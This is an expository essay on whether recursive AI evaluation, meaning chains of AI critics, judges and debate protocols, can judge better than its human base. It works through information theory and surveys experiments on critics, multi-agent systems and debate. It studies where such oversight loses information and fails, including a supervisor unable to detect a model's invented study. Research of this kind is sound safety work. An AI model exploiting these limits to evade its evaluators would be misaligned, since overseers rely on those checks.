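# Can recursive evaluation know more than its human base? What information theory does and does not rule out

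## What is the argument that an evaluation chain cannot know more than its human base?

Recursive evaluation means judging an AI system's work with the help of other AI systems. Earlier evaluators trained or checked those helpers, and so on back to a base evaluator, a person or in some experiments a weaker model, whose judgments started the process. Researchers took up the idea because they expect AI systems to produce work that people cannot assess unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) calls the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires "scalable oversight".

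A common objection is that an evaluation chain can never judge better than the human at its base. The objection rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, which is the mathematical study of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

### A person, a program and a critic

Suppose a programmer has one day to decide whether a 20,000-line program written by an AI system contains a security fault. She cannot read it all carefully in that time, so she uses a second model, a critic, to point out suspicious passages. Other people trained the critic by marking faults in shorter programs and rewarding it when its remarks helped them. The programmer reads the remarks, looks at the passages and gives her verdict. Her assisted verdicts can then train a stronger critic for longer programs, and the cycle can repeat.

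OpenAI has already run the first round of this cycle. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an experiment in which people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them. The team then used human feedback to train a critic to point out flaws, and the critic missed fewer bugs than the ordinary ChatGPT model. It remained unclear whether the critic helped people judge code more accurately, because their average accuracy rose by less than the noise in the measurement.

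Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had earlier described the full recursion in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They called it recursive reward modeling and presented it as a variant of an older proposal, iterated amplification. At the first step, an agent is trained on a user's feedback alone. At each later step, the previous agent helps the user evaluate the next one, for instance by summarizing a long text or solving part of the problem. Simpler chains are already common in business. According to *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), firms use language models to judge language models when they lack the time or money for panels of people, which raises the question of how to evaluate the judges.

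### Target, verdict and bits

The target, Y, is the fact or quality that an evaluation is meant to get right, here whether a program contains a fault. The verdict, V, is the answer that an evaluator or a chain gives. A good evaluator is one whose verdicts track the target over many programs.

Entropy measures how uncertain the target is before anyone has judged it. For a target whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy H(Y) is the average of log₂(1/p), measured in bits. If half of all programs are faulty, H(Y) is 1 bit. If one program in ten is faulty, a guess of "no fault" is right 90% of the time, and H(Y) falls to 0.469 bits. If every program is faulty, H(Y) is zero. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, interprets entropy as the smallest average penalty a forecaster can expect when the penalty for each forecast is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the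 forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Mutual information, written I(Y;V), is the amount by which the verdict reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y;V) = H(Y) − H(Y|V)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the target that remains after someone has heard the verdict. A verdict unrelated to the target carries zero bits, and one that is always right carries all of H(Y). Because the measure is an average over a population of cases, it describes an evaluator's record on programs of a certain kind, not its performance on a single program. The measure also doesn't depend on how the verdicts are labeled. On a yes/no question, the verdicts of a reviewer who is wrong 80% of the time carry as many bits as those of one who is right 80% of the time, because anyone who knew her habit could reverse her verdicts.

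### The data processing inequality

Let S be the human's judgment, and let V be the verdict of a later evaluator who works from S. The theorem has one condition, which is that V depends on Y only through S. A clerk who sees the programmer's completed form, and never the program, meets it. Among all the forms marked "no fault", the clerk's verdicts come out the same way whether or not the program behind the form has one. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a Markov chain and write it Y → S → V. Under that condition,

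I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;S)

The clerk's verdict carries at most as many bits about the program as the form did.

The proof takes a few lines and needs only the chain rule for mutual information. By that rule, the bits that S and V together carry about Y equal the bits that S carries, plus whatever V adds for someone who already knows S. The order of the two makes no difference to the total, so one can write it in two ways:

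I(Y;S,V) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;V|S)

I(Y;S,V) = I(Y;V) + I(Y;S|V)

The condition makes I(Y;V|S) zero, since the clerk's verdict adds nothing for someone who has the form. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(Y;S) = I(Y;V) + I(Y;S|V)

The final term cannot be negative. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) show this by writing the term as an average of divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and are never negative. So I(Y;S) is at least I(Y;V), as claimed.

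The two sides are equal when I(Y;S|V) is zero, meaning that V keeps all the information S has about the target. Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a Duke University course on information theory, gives the example of a bent coin. The number of heads contains everything the full record of tosses reveals about the coin's bias, so a statistician estimating the bias can discard the record.

The proof does not depend on how the evaluator produces V from S. Xie summarizes the result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The evaluator may be a clerk or a very capable AI system, and it may take a second or a century. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that the theorem covers both deterministic and probabilistic processing.

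### A verdict at second hand

Take a yes/no question with even odds, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and a human whose verdict is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. After hearing her verdict, a listener faces odds of 80 to 20, and the entropy of those odds is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits

Her verdict therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. This is less than "80% right" might suggest, because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

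Suppose a second evaluator sees only the human's verdict, passes it on unchanged 90% of the time and accidentally reverses it the other 10%. The second evaluator is right if the human was right and the verdict was passed on unchanged (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the human was wrong and the verdict was reversed (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That adds up to 74%, and the same calculation as before gives 0.173 bits. A third evaluator who relays the second's verdict with the same reliability is right 69.2% of the time and carries 0.109 bits. With ten such relays after the human, the last verdict is right about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

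Careful engineering could remove the slips. Leike, Krueger and colleagues left open whether mistakes in such a chain grow from step to step or whether training can dampen them, for example by using several agents at once. But the inequality limits even a chain with perfect relays. Such a chain would stay at 0.278 bits and 80%, and no design that works from her verdict alone would raise either figure.

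*Interaction Scaling* (2026), whose appendix applies the inequality to AI models that review their own work, cautions that the theorem bounds information and does not directly bound quality. The objection therefore needs a way to get from a limit on information to a limit on accuracy. For the even-odds question, Fano's inequality provides one. It implies that on a yes/no question the entropy of the error rate must be at least H(Y|V), the uncertainty left after the verdict. A verdict with at most 0.278 bits leaves at least 0.722 bits, and an error rate has that much entropy only if it is between 20% and 80%. The verdict can therefore be at most 80% accurate.

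When one outcome is much more likely than the other, a signal can carry information without improving the accuracy of the best guess. Suppose one program in ten is faulty, and a warning light comes on for a fifth of all programs. Of those, 30% are faulty, compared with 5% of the rest. The light carries about 0.06 bits of information about whether a program is faulty. Yet someone who must guess "fault" or "no fault" should guess "no fault" whether or not the light is on, and will be right 90% of the time, the same as without the light. Counting bits is therefore not enough to compare two evaluators in general.

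A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s covers the general case. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) defines one signal as a garbling of another if a rule, possibly a random one, can produce the first from the second without consulting the facts. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that every rational decision-maker, whatever her prior beliefs and whatever she stands to lose, does at least as well with the original signal as with the garbled one. A later evaluator who works only from the human's judgment garbles it in this sense.

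### The objection

The argument against recursive evaluation now fits in three lines:

1. The chain learns about the target only from the human's judgments.
2. Each later level only processes what it received from the level below.
3. Therefore no level can judge better than the human.

The conclusion follows from the premises, given two clarifications. "The human's judgments" has to mean everything the human supplied, including all the marks and ratings used in training, because a large collection of judgments can carry more bits than any one of them. "Better than the human" has to mean better than the best use anyone could make of those judgments. Otherwise the reviewer who is wrong 80% of the time would be a counterexample, since the next level could reverse her verdicts and be right 80% of the time. But to do so on purpose, that level would need the information that she is usually wrong,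 which by premise 1 could come only from her.

Mason and Anand (2026) make a version of this argument in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. In their example, a user asks a model what a certain Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study may exist, or the model may have invented it and written a plausible summary. A supervisor who reads only the text and lacks the budget to check it cannot tell which is true. Mason and Anand then consider adding more judges, each supervising the one before. They argue that if each judge sees only the previous judge's output, no later judge can draw a distinction that the first could not, and by induction no number of layers helps. They verified formal results in the paper with proof-checking software, but note that this does not settle whether the definitions describe real systems.

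The argument persuades partly because its premises seem to simply describe how people build these chains. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes recursive reward modeling as a process in which the first agent learns from pure human feedback and each later level relies on feedback from the level below. Most objections to AI oversight concern current systems, so a better model might overcome them. This argument's premises include nothing about how capable the evaluators are, so, like a conservation law, it seems to hold however much they improve. The idea that a chain could know more than its human base also sounds like getting something for nothing. People have seen rumors and photocopies get worse as they are passed on or recopied, and programmers have long said "garbage in, garbage out."

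Attempts to refute the theorem by example tend to strengthen this impression. Nottingham, a blogger who claims no training in the field, examined a published case in which subtracting a distribution's true mean from each data point makes the data more useful to a reasoner. The reasoner did not know the true mean, so subtracting it added information. The example therefore does not refute the theorem.

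Two questions remain open: whether the theorem's condition describes the chains that people actually build, and whether the theorem measures what the human lacks. The first question concerns premise 1. *Interaction Scaling* uses the same theorem with a different quantity in place of S. It puts the ceiling at the information that the model and its task input already contain, and does not mention a human's judgments. The right quantity depends on what each evaluator has access to. The critic in the programming example had read the program as well as the reviewers' marks, and it is unclear whether that counts as learning about the target from a source other than the human.

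The other question concerns the programmer herself. Her verdict carried 0.278 bits, but she had all twenty thousand lines in front of her. If she misses a fault in the code, she may lack evidence about the program, or she may have all the evidence but lack the time and skill to work out what follows from it. The inequality limits how much a signal can reveal, and it is not obvious that she has reached that limit.

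## When does the data processing inequality apply to an evaluation chain?

The clerk who sees only the programmer's completed form meets the theorem's condition, but few evaluators work that way. A model that reviews a program reads the program itself, and was trained on manuals, bug reports and other people's code that the programmer may never have seen. The inequality's implications for such a chain depend on all of these inputs.

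### The chain with all its inputs

Let X be the question, meaning the material the evaluators can examine, which here is the program. S is still everything the human supplied, including her verdict on this program and any marks used to train the critic. W is side information, meaning evidence about the target that reaches the chain other than through the human's judgments. It can come from a model's pretraining (the large body of text it learned from before anyone rated its answers), a search engine, or a second reviewer.

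The evaluators form the verdict V from all of these, so the Markov chain is

Y → (X, S, W) → V

and the theorem gives

I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;X,S,W)

The chain rule shows how far this ceiling can lie above the one in the objection:

I(Y;X,S,W) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S) + I(Y;W|S,X)

I(Y;S) is the original upper bound. I(Y;X|S) is the information about Y that the program adds for someone who already has the human's judgments, and I(Y;W|S,X) is what the side information adds after that. The objection holds only if both additions are zero. They are zero for the clerk, who has neither the program nor any other evidence about it.

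They are usually not zero for the critic. If a program's text determines whether it contains a fault, X alone carries all of H(Y). If a fault is as likely as not, the ceiling is then 1 bit, the information in a perfect verdict, so the inequality rules out no level of accuracy. Whether an evaluator can work out the answer from the text depends on computation, which the theorem does not measure.

Side information can help an evaluator even when it reveals nothing by itself. Suppose half of all programs set a timeout of 30 and half set one of 30,000. Half of the libraries they call expect seconds and half expect milliseconds, and every combination is equally common. A program is faulty if it passes 30 to a library that expects milliseconds, or 30,000 to one that expects seconds. Someone with only the program or only the library's manual learns nothing about whether the program is faulty, but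 someone with both can always tell. Pretraining often helps an evaluator in this way. A model that learned the manual has no advance evidence about whether a particular program is faulty, but it can use the manual to interpret that program.

### Three signals, each right 80% of the time

In the earlier example, the answer to a yes/no question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the human's verdict is right 80% of the time. Now the chain adds a second reviewer and an automated scanner, each also right 80% of the time, and takes the majority verdict. If the three make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

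That verdict carries 0.518 bits, against 0.278 for the human's alone. As calculated earlier, nobody who works only from her verdict can be right more than 80% of the time, so the chain exceeds the ceiling in the objection. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the three signals together carry 0.594 bits. The majority verdict loses some of that information because it treats a unanimous vote, which is right 98.5% of the time, like a split one, which is right 80% of the time.

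The gain depends on how independent the errors are. If the second reviewer and the scanner always repeated the human's answer, the majority would be right 80% of the time. If they repeated it in a random half of the cases and judged independently in the other half, the majority would be right 84.8% of the time. Language models that learned from much the same text may share many mistakes, so a panel of them can be little more accurate than one member.

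Someone must also establish that the scanner is reliable enough to use as evidence. The human can do this despite her own mistakes. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the scanner's. Over many programs, she will agree with a scanner that is right 80% of the time in about 68% of cases, and with one that is wrong 80% of the time in about 32%. Her judgments can therefore calibrate the scanner even though they did not produce its verdicts.

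### An error floor for learners supervised by humans

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, set out to prove that a system trained on human signals cannot get below a certain error rate, no matter how large it is or how much data it has. In his model, the true answer to a question X is f*(X), where f* is an unknown rule. A human gives a signal S that may differ from the true answer because of random noise, her preferences, or limits on what she can express. The learner sees the questions and signals but not the true answers.

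The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that all information about the target available during training passes through the human, which is the premise of the objection. The second is that training succeeds completely, so the learner ends up with a rule that fits the human's signals as well as any available rule can. The third, which he calls strict minimizer separation, is that every rule that best fits the human's signals does worse on the true answers than the best available rule, by at least some amount γ greater than zero. Under these assumptions, the learner's excess error is at least γ.

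In the proof, training leads to a rule that best fits the human's signals, and by the separation assumption every such rule has an excess error of at least γ. The proof doesn't use the assumption that all information passes through the human. The separation assumption already sets this error floor, and the theorem extends it to the trained system.

Two imaginary reviewers show that this floor is separate from the loss of information. One reverses every verdict. Her labels still carry the full bit, but a learner that predicts them perfectly is wrong every time. The other gets a random 20% of programs wrong. Each of her labels carries only 0.278 bits, but the true rule still predicts them best, so γ is zero for a learner that can represent that rule and has enough labels. (A later section explains how averaging many noisy labels achieves this.) The second reviewer is a counterexample to Rodriguez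 Dominguez's general claim that a learner faces a positive floor whenever the human signal leaves out some information about the target.

He also gives a version that does use the data processing inequality. He treats the trained system's parameters, Θ, as the end of a chain Y → S → Θ, so I(Y;Θ) is at most I(Y;S). He then applies rate–distortion theory, which gives the minimum number of bits about a target needed to reproduce it with a given average error. If the parameters carry too few bits about Y, the error must be large.

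The difficulty is that the system uses both its parameters and the question to answer. For example, the parameters of a system that has learned to recognize even numbers carry no information about whether the next number will be even, but the system is right every time once it has the number. In Rodriguez Dominguez's setup, the target is f*(X), so the question determines the answer, and a ceiling that included X would equal H(Y).

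The inequality does limit the learner if the unknown is the rule f* rather than the answer to one question. A fresh question reveals nothing about the rule, so the learner has to get its evidence about the rule from somewhere else. One of his other results fits this reading. Suppose the human cannot tell whether a certain kind of encryption code is sound, and rates it "fine" either way. No number of such ratings will settle whether it is sound, and a learner with no other evidence will be wrong about it at least as often as the less likely answer is true. This result depends on the assumption that the learner's information about the code passes through the human. A published attack on that kind of encryption in the pretraining text would break that assumption.

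Rodriguez Dominguez limits the floor to cases where human supervision is the main source of information about the target. He lists program execution, document retrieval and other tools as ways to lower or remove the floor. He excludes signals from models, which he says can reduce noise but add nothing "fundamentally new" about the target. His own accounting does not support that exclusion, because his chain-rule split of the information in human, model and auxiliary signals includes a term for what the model's signal adds to the human's. That term is zero if the model computes its signal from the human's signals alone, but nothing in the setup requires this. For a model that reads the program and is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the human's, the term is 0.18 bits.

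His experiments do not settle the point. In a test on real preference data, the auxiliary channel was a language model, TinyLlama, which scored each response by how probable its text was. Mixing in that score raised the accuracy of the three reward models by 0.7 to 5.9 percentage points. But the task was to choose the better of two responses, and every accuracy in the main comparison was below the 50% expected from guessing. The smallest model went from 39.9% to 45.8%. Reversing its choices would have given 60.1% accuracy before the mixing and 54.2% after, so the mixing reduced the number of bits its choices carried about which response was better.

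In another test, on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, the auxiliary signal reported whether a solution's final answer was correct. Accuracy was 69.6% with the human-style signal alone and 100% with the auxiliary signal alone. As expected, an answer key removes the floor. The more useful result came from programming problems, where the auxiliary signal again revealed which solution was correct. A mixture that gave it half the weight scored 48.1%, the same as with no auxiliary signal, because the method used to rescale the two signals cancelled its effect. The ceiling depends on a chain's inputs, but a poor rule for combining them can leave the verdict far below it.

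### Messages against the full context

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to systems in which several AI agents divide up a problem and send each other messages. Let Y be the answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that the agents produce from it. Then Y → C → M is a Markov chain, so the messages carry at most as much information about the answer as the context does.

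They then prove a bound on error directly, without measuring information in bits. Someone who has the full context can generate the messages in the same way, apply any method of answering from them, and be right as often as someone who has only the messages. So the best method that uses the context is at least as good as the best method that uses the messages. This is Blackwell's garbling argument in a new setting.

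The qualification "best possible" matters because the proof compares methods with no limit on computation, and simulating the agents requires doing all of their work. Tran and Kiela present the result as describing what happens under a fixed budget of thinking tokens, the units of text a model generates as intermediate reasoning, but the proof includes no such budget.

Their experiment does impose one. They gave four models questions that require several linked facts, from the test sets FRAMES and MuSiQue, and compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs under the same requested budget. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, a series of workers each do one step, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the debate design, two agents answer separately and criticize each other before a judge chooses. The averages over all models and both test sets were as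 follows.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the highest average, though its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. At 100 tokens it was well behind, but Tran and Kiela disregard that result because the models produce no useful reasoning with so few tokens. Token use also wasn't equal in practice. With a requested budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 tokens as a single agent and 281 in the sequential design.

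The data processing inequality cannot explain these differences, because the systems had the same evidence. Both worked from the question and the model's weights, since the sequential system's prompts repeat the original question to each worker and to the aggregator. Everything either system wrote came from those inputs and some random sampling, so neither had more information about the answer than the other. The advantage also reverses at 100 tokens, which would not happen if it came from the theorem. The gap reflects what each system did with its inputs, including the loss from splitting a line of reasoning into pieces.

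Tran and Kiela recognize an exception that matters more for oversight than the main result. Models use long contexts imperfectly, so let C̃ be the part of the context that a single agent effectively uses. The theorem guarantees that C carries at least as much information as M, but not that C̃ does. Messages from helpers who worked through the whole context can therefore give a reader more information than the reader's own partial grasp of it.

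To test this, they corrupted the reasoning text of one model, Qwen3-30B, and had it answer from the damaged version. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential system 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the sequential system scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. Masking 70% of the text gave the sequential system a smaller lead, while deleting 70% or adding irrelevant sentences left the single agent ahead. These are small differences on one model and one set of questions. The corruption also left the question intact, so it degraded the model's computation rather than its evidence.

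The programmer with one day and 20,000 lines is in the degraded agent's position. If she has time to read only 2,000 lines properly, C̃ is those lines. A critic that has read the other 18,000 can send her a message containing more information about the fault than the lines she read. The full program still contains at least as much information about the fault as the message, but she doesn't have time to read the whole program.

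### Debate with and without the evidence

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applied the inequality to debates among copies of the same model. The copies receive some evidence E, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, and must decide whether it supports a claim. Let Oᵗ be everything they write in round t. Shin states four conditions for a closed system: the agents share the same parameters, they receive the evidence once at the start, each round depends only on the round before, and the protocol combines the agents' outputs symmetrically. Then E → O⁰ → O¹ → … is a Markov chain, and

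I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ)

The bound follows from the conditions on the evidence and on the order of the rounds. It does not require shared parameters or symmetry. Shin notes that a closed debate between different models also cannot recover evidence missing from the opening round.

This limit applies to information about the evidence, whereas the objection to recursive evaluation concerns information about the target. An abstract contains thousands of bits, and a yes/no verdict on whether it supports a claim contains at most one. A correct verdict therefore discards nearly all the information about the abstract but keeps everything relevant to the question. Shin shows that a debate ending in a vote among K options retains at most log₂ K bits about the evidence. For a yes/no target, one bit is enough for a perfect verdict.

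The experiments scored how well the evidence supported each response's reasoning. A model splits each response into claims, and a program checks whether some passage is similar to each claim and implies it. On 300 scientific claims, GPT-4o answering alone was right 58.8% of the time and had a support score of 0.349. A majority-vote debate was right 53.6% of the time and had a support score of 0.006. The fall in support is less dramatic than it looks because the debate output only a verdict of about 30 characters, which left almost no reasoning to score. A different debate design, which kept more of its reasoning, was right 51.7% of the time and had a support score of 0.200.

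Shin states that the score does not directly estimate mutual information. In one debate, the score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. Mutual information cannot rise in a closed chain, so the score tracks it only loosely.

If the agents reread the evidence in each round, the chain is no longer closed and the limit set by the first round disappears. Shin proves that information about the evidence never falls if each round keeps the earlier text and adds something written with the evidence in view. Keeping the earlier text is enough to guarantee this, because adding text cannot remove information already there. Only rereading lets the information grow, up to all that the evidence contains.

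Shin tested a protocol with rereading that restored the support score but not accuracy. One agent gives its reasoning, another asks questions about weak points, and a third answers them by consulting the evidence again. The protocol's support score was 0.343, almost the same as for the model answering alone, but its accuracy was 48.2%, more than ten points below the model's. Shin describes the protocol as a way to keep reasoning grounded, not to get more answers right. A similar protocol, whose agents received the evidence at the start but did not consult it again, still scored 0.308 on support. Shin treats the difference as the effect of rereading but elsewhere credits it to the way the prompts frame the task, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

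Shin concludes that proposals to oversee AI systems through debate rest on assumptions that fail unless the protocol brings in external evidence. This is true of protocols that meet the closed-system conditions, but many do not. As Shin says, the bound does not apply to a debate whose prompts include the source text in every round. It also does not apply to ordinary step-by-step reasoning by a single model, because the evidence stays in the model's context while it writes. Shin counts such reasoning as closed only when it is interpreted as a process in which each step depends only on the one before.

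The debates could also reach the answer without using the evidence. Their accuracy fell much less than their support scores, and Shin suggests this is because the models often retrieve the correct verdict from memory (W in the notation used here).

### Listing the routes

Whether the inequality limits a particular chain to its human base depends on every route by which evidence about the target enters. Once the target and the population of cases are fixed, these routes can be listed by recording what each evaluator sees when it judges and what shaped it beforehand. The test then compares two groups of cases in which the human's judgments are the same, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. If the other items on the list, taken together, still tend to differ between the groups, the human's judgments do not limit the chain. The items must be considered together because some, like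 the program and the library manual in the timeout example, are useless separately.

When an evaluator uses a tool to run a program on a fixed test input, the result usually follows from the program's text, so the run adds computation but no information beyond X. A query to a live customer database can return a fact that is not in the program, so it belongs under W.

In Mason and Anand's row of judges, each judge sees only the previous judge's output, so no new information enters after the first judge and their conclusion stands. If one judge can search a library catalogue for Dr. Yamamoto's study, that judge has a new source of information and the induction stops there. A model trained as a judge only on human ratings has more sources than it appears to, because it also draws on its pretraining and the answer it is judging.

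Helpers can also cut off an evaluator's direct access to the evidence. In recursive reward modeling, an agent may summarize a long text for the user. If she reads only the summary, she is limited to what it preserved. A later evaluator faces the same limit if he sees only her verdict, but not if he goes back to the text.

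## What can computation add when the question already contains the answer?

Anyone who knows that a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself has all the information needed to decide whether 2,047 is prime. Most people still can't answer at once. The number ends in 7, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and its digits add up to 13, so 3 doesn't either. Someone who keeps trying primes in order will fail with 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 before finding that 2,047 = 23 × 89. Someone who is told to try 23 needs only one division.

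The hint saves work, but in bits it adds nothing to the number itself. Entropy describes a population, so take the 50 odd numbers between 2,000 and 2,100 and draw one at random. Let X be the number and Y whether it is prime. Fourteen of the 50 are prime, so H(Y) is 0.855 bits. Each number has only one right answer, so no uncertainty remains for a given X, and H(Y|X) = 0. Therefore

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.855 bits

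and, for any hint M,

I(Y;M|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M) = 0 − 0 = 0

Here the data processing inequality reduces to I(Y;V) ≤ H(Y). Every verdict satisfies this bound, because no verdict can remove more uncertainty than there was at the start. Verdicts from a mathematician who is always right carry 0.855 bits about the answer, while those from a child who always says "not prime" carry zero, even though the child is right for 36 of the 50 numbers. The inequality holds for both, so it doesn't help predict who can answer the question.

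The same is true of the programmer with 20,000 lines, if the program's text determines whether it has a fault.

Mathematicians distinguish between specifying an answer and knowing it. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) asks why nobody could beat that record by naming "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". The phrase picks out exactly one number, and a program could be guaranteed to find it eventually. The paper answers that there is a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, but no known method of comparable speed that provably finds the next prime.

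### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. It starts from a set of forecasting methods, 𝒱, that the reader is able to use. (This 𝒱 is a set of methods, not a verdict.) Each method f turns the material x into a probability for every possible answer, and it can also make a forecast with no material, written f[∅]. The penalty for a forecast is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the true answer. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in 𝒱 can achieve:

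H_𝒱(Y|X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of log₂(1/f\[X](Y))

H_𝒱(Y|∅) is the same quantity without the material. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive 𝒱-information, is the difference:

I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X)

The definition of usable information requires that the reader can always ignore the material, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱, the set of methods available to the reader, contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

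Suppose a reader can use only three facts about a number: how many digits it has, whether it ends in 5, and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. This reader can recognize 24 of the 50 numbers above as multiples of 3 or 5. Of the other 26, which include 2,047, 14 are prime, so the reader's best forecast for each is a 54% chance that it is prime. The average penalty over all 50 is 0.518 bits, and the usable information is 0.855 − 0.518 = 0.34 bits.

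Now a program replaces each number with its smallest prime factor. It turns 2,047 into 23 and leaves the prime 2,053 unchanged. The same reader can now answer correctly every time, because the composite numbers now have one or two digits and the primes still have four. Usable information has risen from 0.34 to 0.855 bits, while mutual information has stayed at 0.855. The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information.

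Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA encryption, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. In a toy version, the recipient might publish the numbers 2,047 and 3. To send the message 20, the sender cubes it to get 8,000, divides by 2,047 and sends the remainder, 1,859. A recipient who knows the factors 23 and 89 can calculate that the decrypting exponent is 59, because 3 × 59 is one more than a multiple of 88, the least common multiple of 23 − 1 and 89 − 1. Raising 1,859 to the 59th power, dividing by 2,047 and taking the remainder gives back 20.

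Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them on ordinary computers. Anyone with unlimited computation could factor them, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with any target as the plain text. But for a reader who can only process ordinary language, the usable information in the encrypted text is about zero, and decryption raises it.

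Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used the measure to compare machine and human readers of product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They trained language models to predict whether an AI agent would select a product, with and without the listing's text. After the release of ChatGPT, the information in listings that a machine could use rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. They found little or no change for human readers. The models predicted the agent's decision, not a fact about the product, so the increase doesn't mean that the agents chose better.

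### Did computation break the theorem?

Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, "invalidating the famous data processing inequality." Nottingham accepts their examples but argues that the extra information enters through the choice of processing function. Someone had to learn which function to apply, usually from far more data than the equations include.

The reply is right about the earlier case of a function that subtracts the true mean from each data point. That case comes from *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* by Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), who measure what a reasoner with limited data and imperfect beliefs can extract from a signal. The reply is also right about their main motivating example, BERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. BERT learned to do this from a large body of text, which would count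 as side information, W, in an evaluation chain.

For encryption, the reply works only in some cases. Nottingham argues that someone who tries every possible key gets many strings of gibberish and needs to know the language to recognize the real message. That can be true of a cipher with a secret key. But with the toy RSA key, anyone can confirm that the message is 20 without knowing any language, by cubing 20, dividing by 2,047 and checking that the remainder is 1,859. No other message from 0 to 2,046 gives that remainder.

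Finding the smallest factor of a number doesn't require data about primes. The method follows from the definition of a prime and is the same for every number, so knowing it reveals nothing about which number came up. Yet the method raised the usable information from 0.34 to 0.855 bits.

So mutual information still obeys the theorem, and Xu and colleagues' result concerns a different quantity. Nottingham is right that a learned function can bring in outside evidence, but wrong if the claim is that every gain from processing comes from that evidence.

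Mutual information remains a ceiling on usable information under a mild condition, that the reader's methods include simply stating how common each answer is. H_𝒱(Y|∅) then equals H(Y), and since no forecasting method can have an average penalty below H(Y|X), I_𝒱(X→Y) is at most I(X;Y). Pimentel and Cotterell prove a similar bound for their own measure, provided that the reasoner's forecast without the signal is at least as close to the truth as the average of her forecasts with it. Processing can increase what a reader extracts only up to that ceiling.

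### Computation that doesn't help the reader

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins from a similar puzzle. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than any person. The rules of chess are short, and they determine the best moves in every position. By Shannon's measure, the trained program therefore contains almost no information that wasn't in the rules and the training procedure, although its learned parameters take up megabytes.

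AlphaZero surpassed people without human judgments of its moves. Because the rules determine who won each game, the feedback underlying its training was always correct, an advantage that many evaluations lack.

Finzi and colleagues measure what an observer with limited time can learn from data. They look for the program that describes the data most briefly within a time limit, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to specify what it fails to predict. The program's length measures the structure the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer. For example, a pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed of k bits into n bits. The output has only k bits of Shannon entropy, but they prove that, if the generator is secure, it has nearly n bits of entropy for an observer with a realistic time limit.

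In an experiment with cellular automata, how well language models learned to predict an outcome depended on the rule that produced it. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule set each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbors. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps, Y, from the starting row, X. Because X completely determines Y, H(Y|X) was zero for every rule. The models learned rule 15 quickly. On rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving as they used more computation. On rule 30 they made no progress.

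Equally long computations produced outputs that were trivial, that a model could gradually learn, or that looked like noise. So an assistant may do a lot of work on a question and still return an output that the evaluator can't use. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task.

### How can a deduction tell anyone something new?

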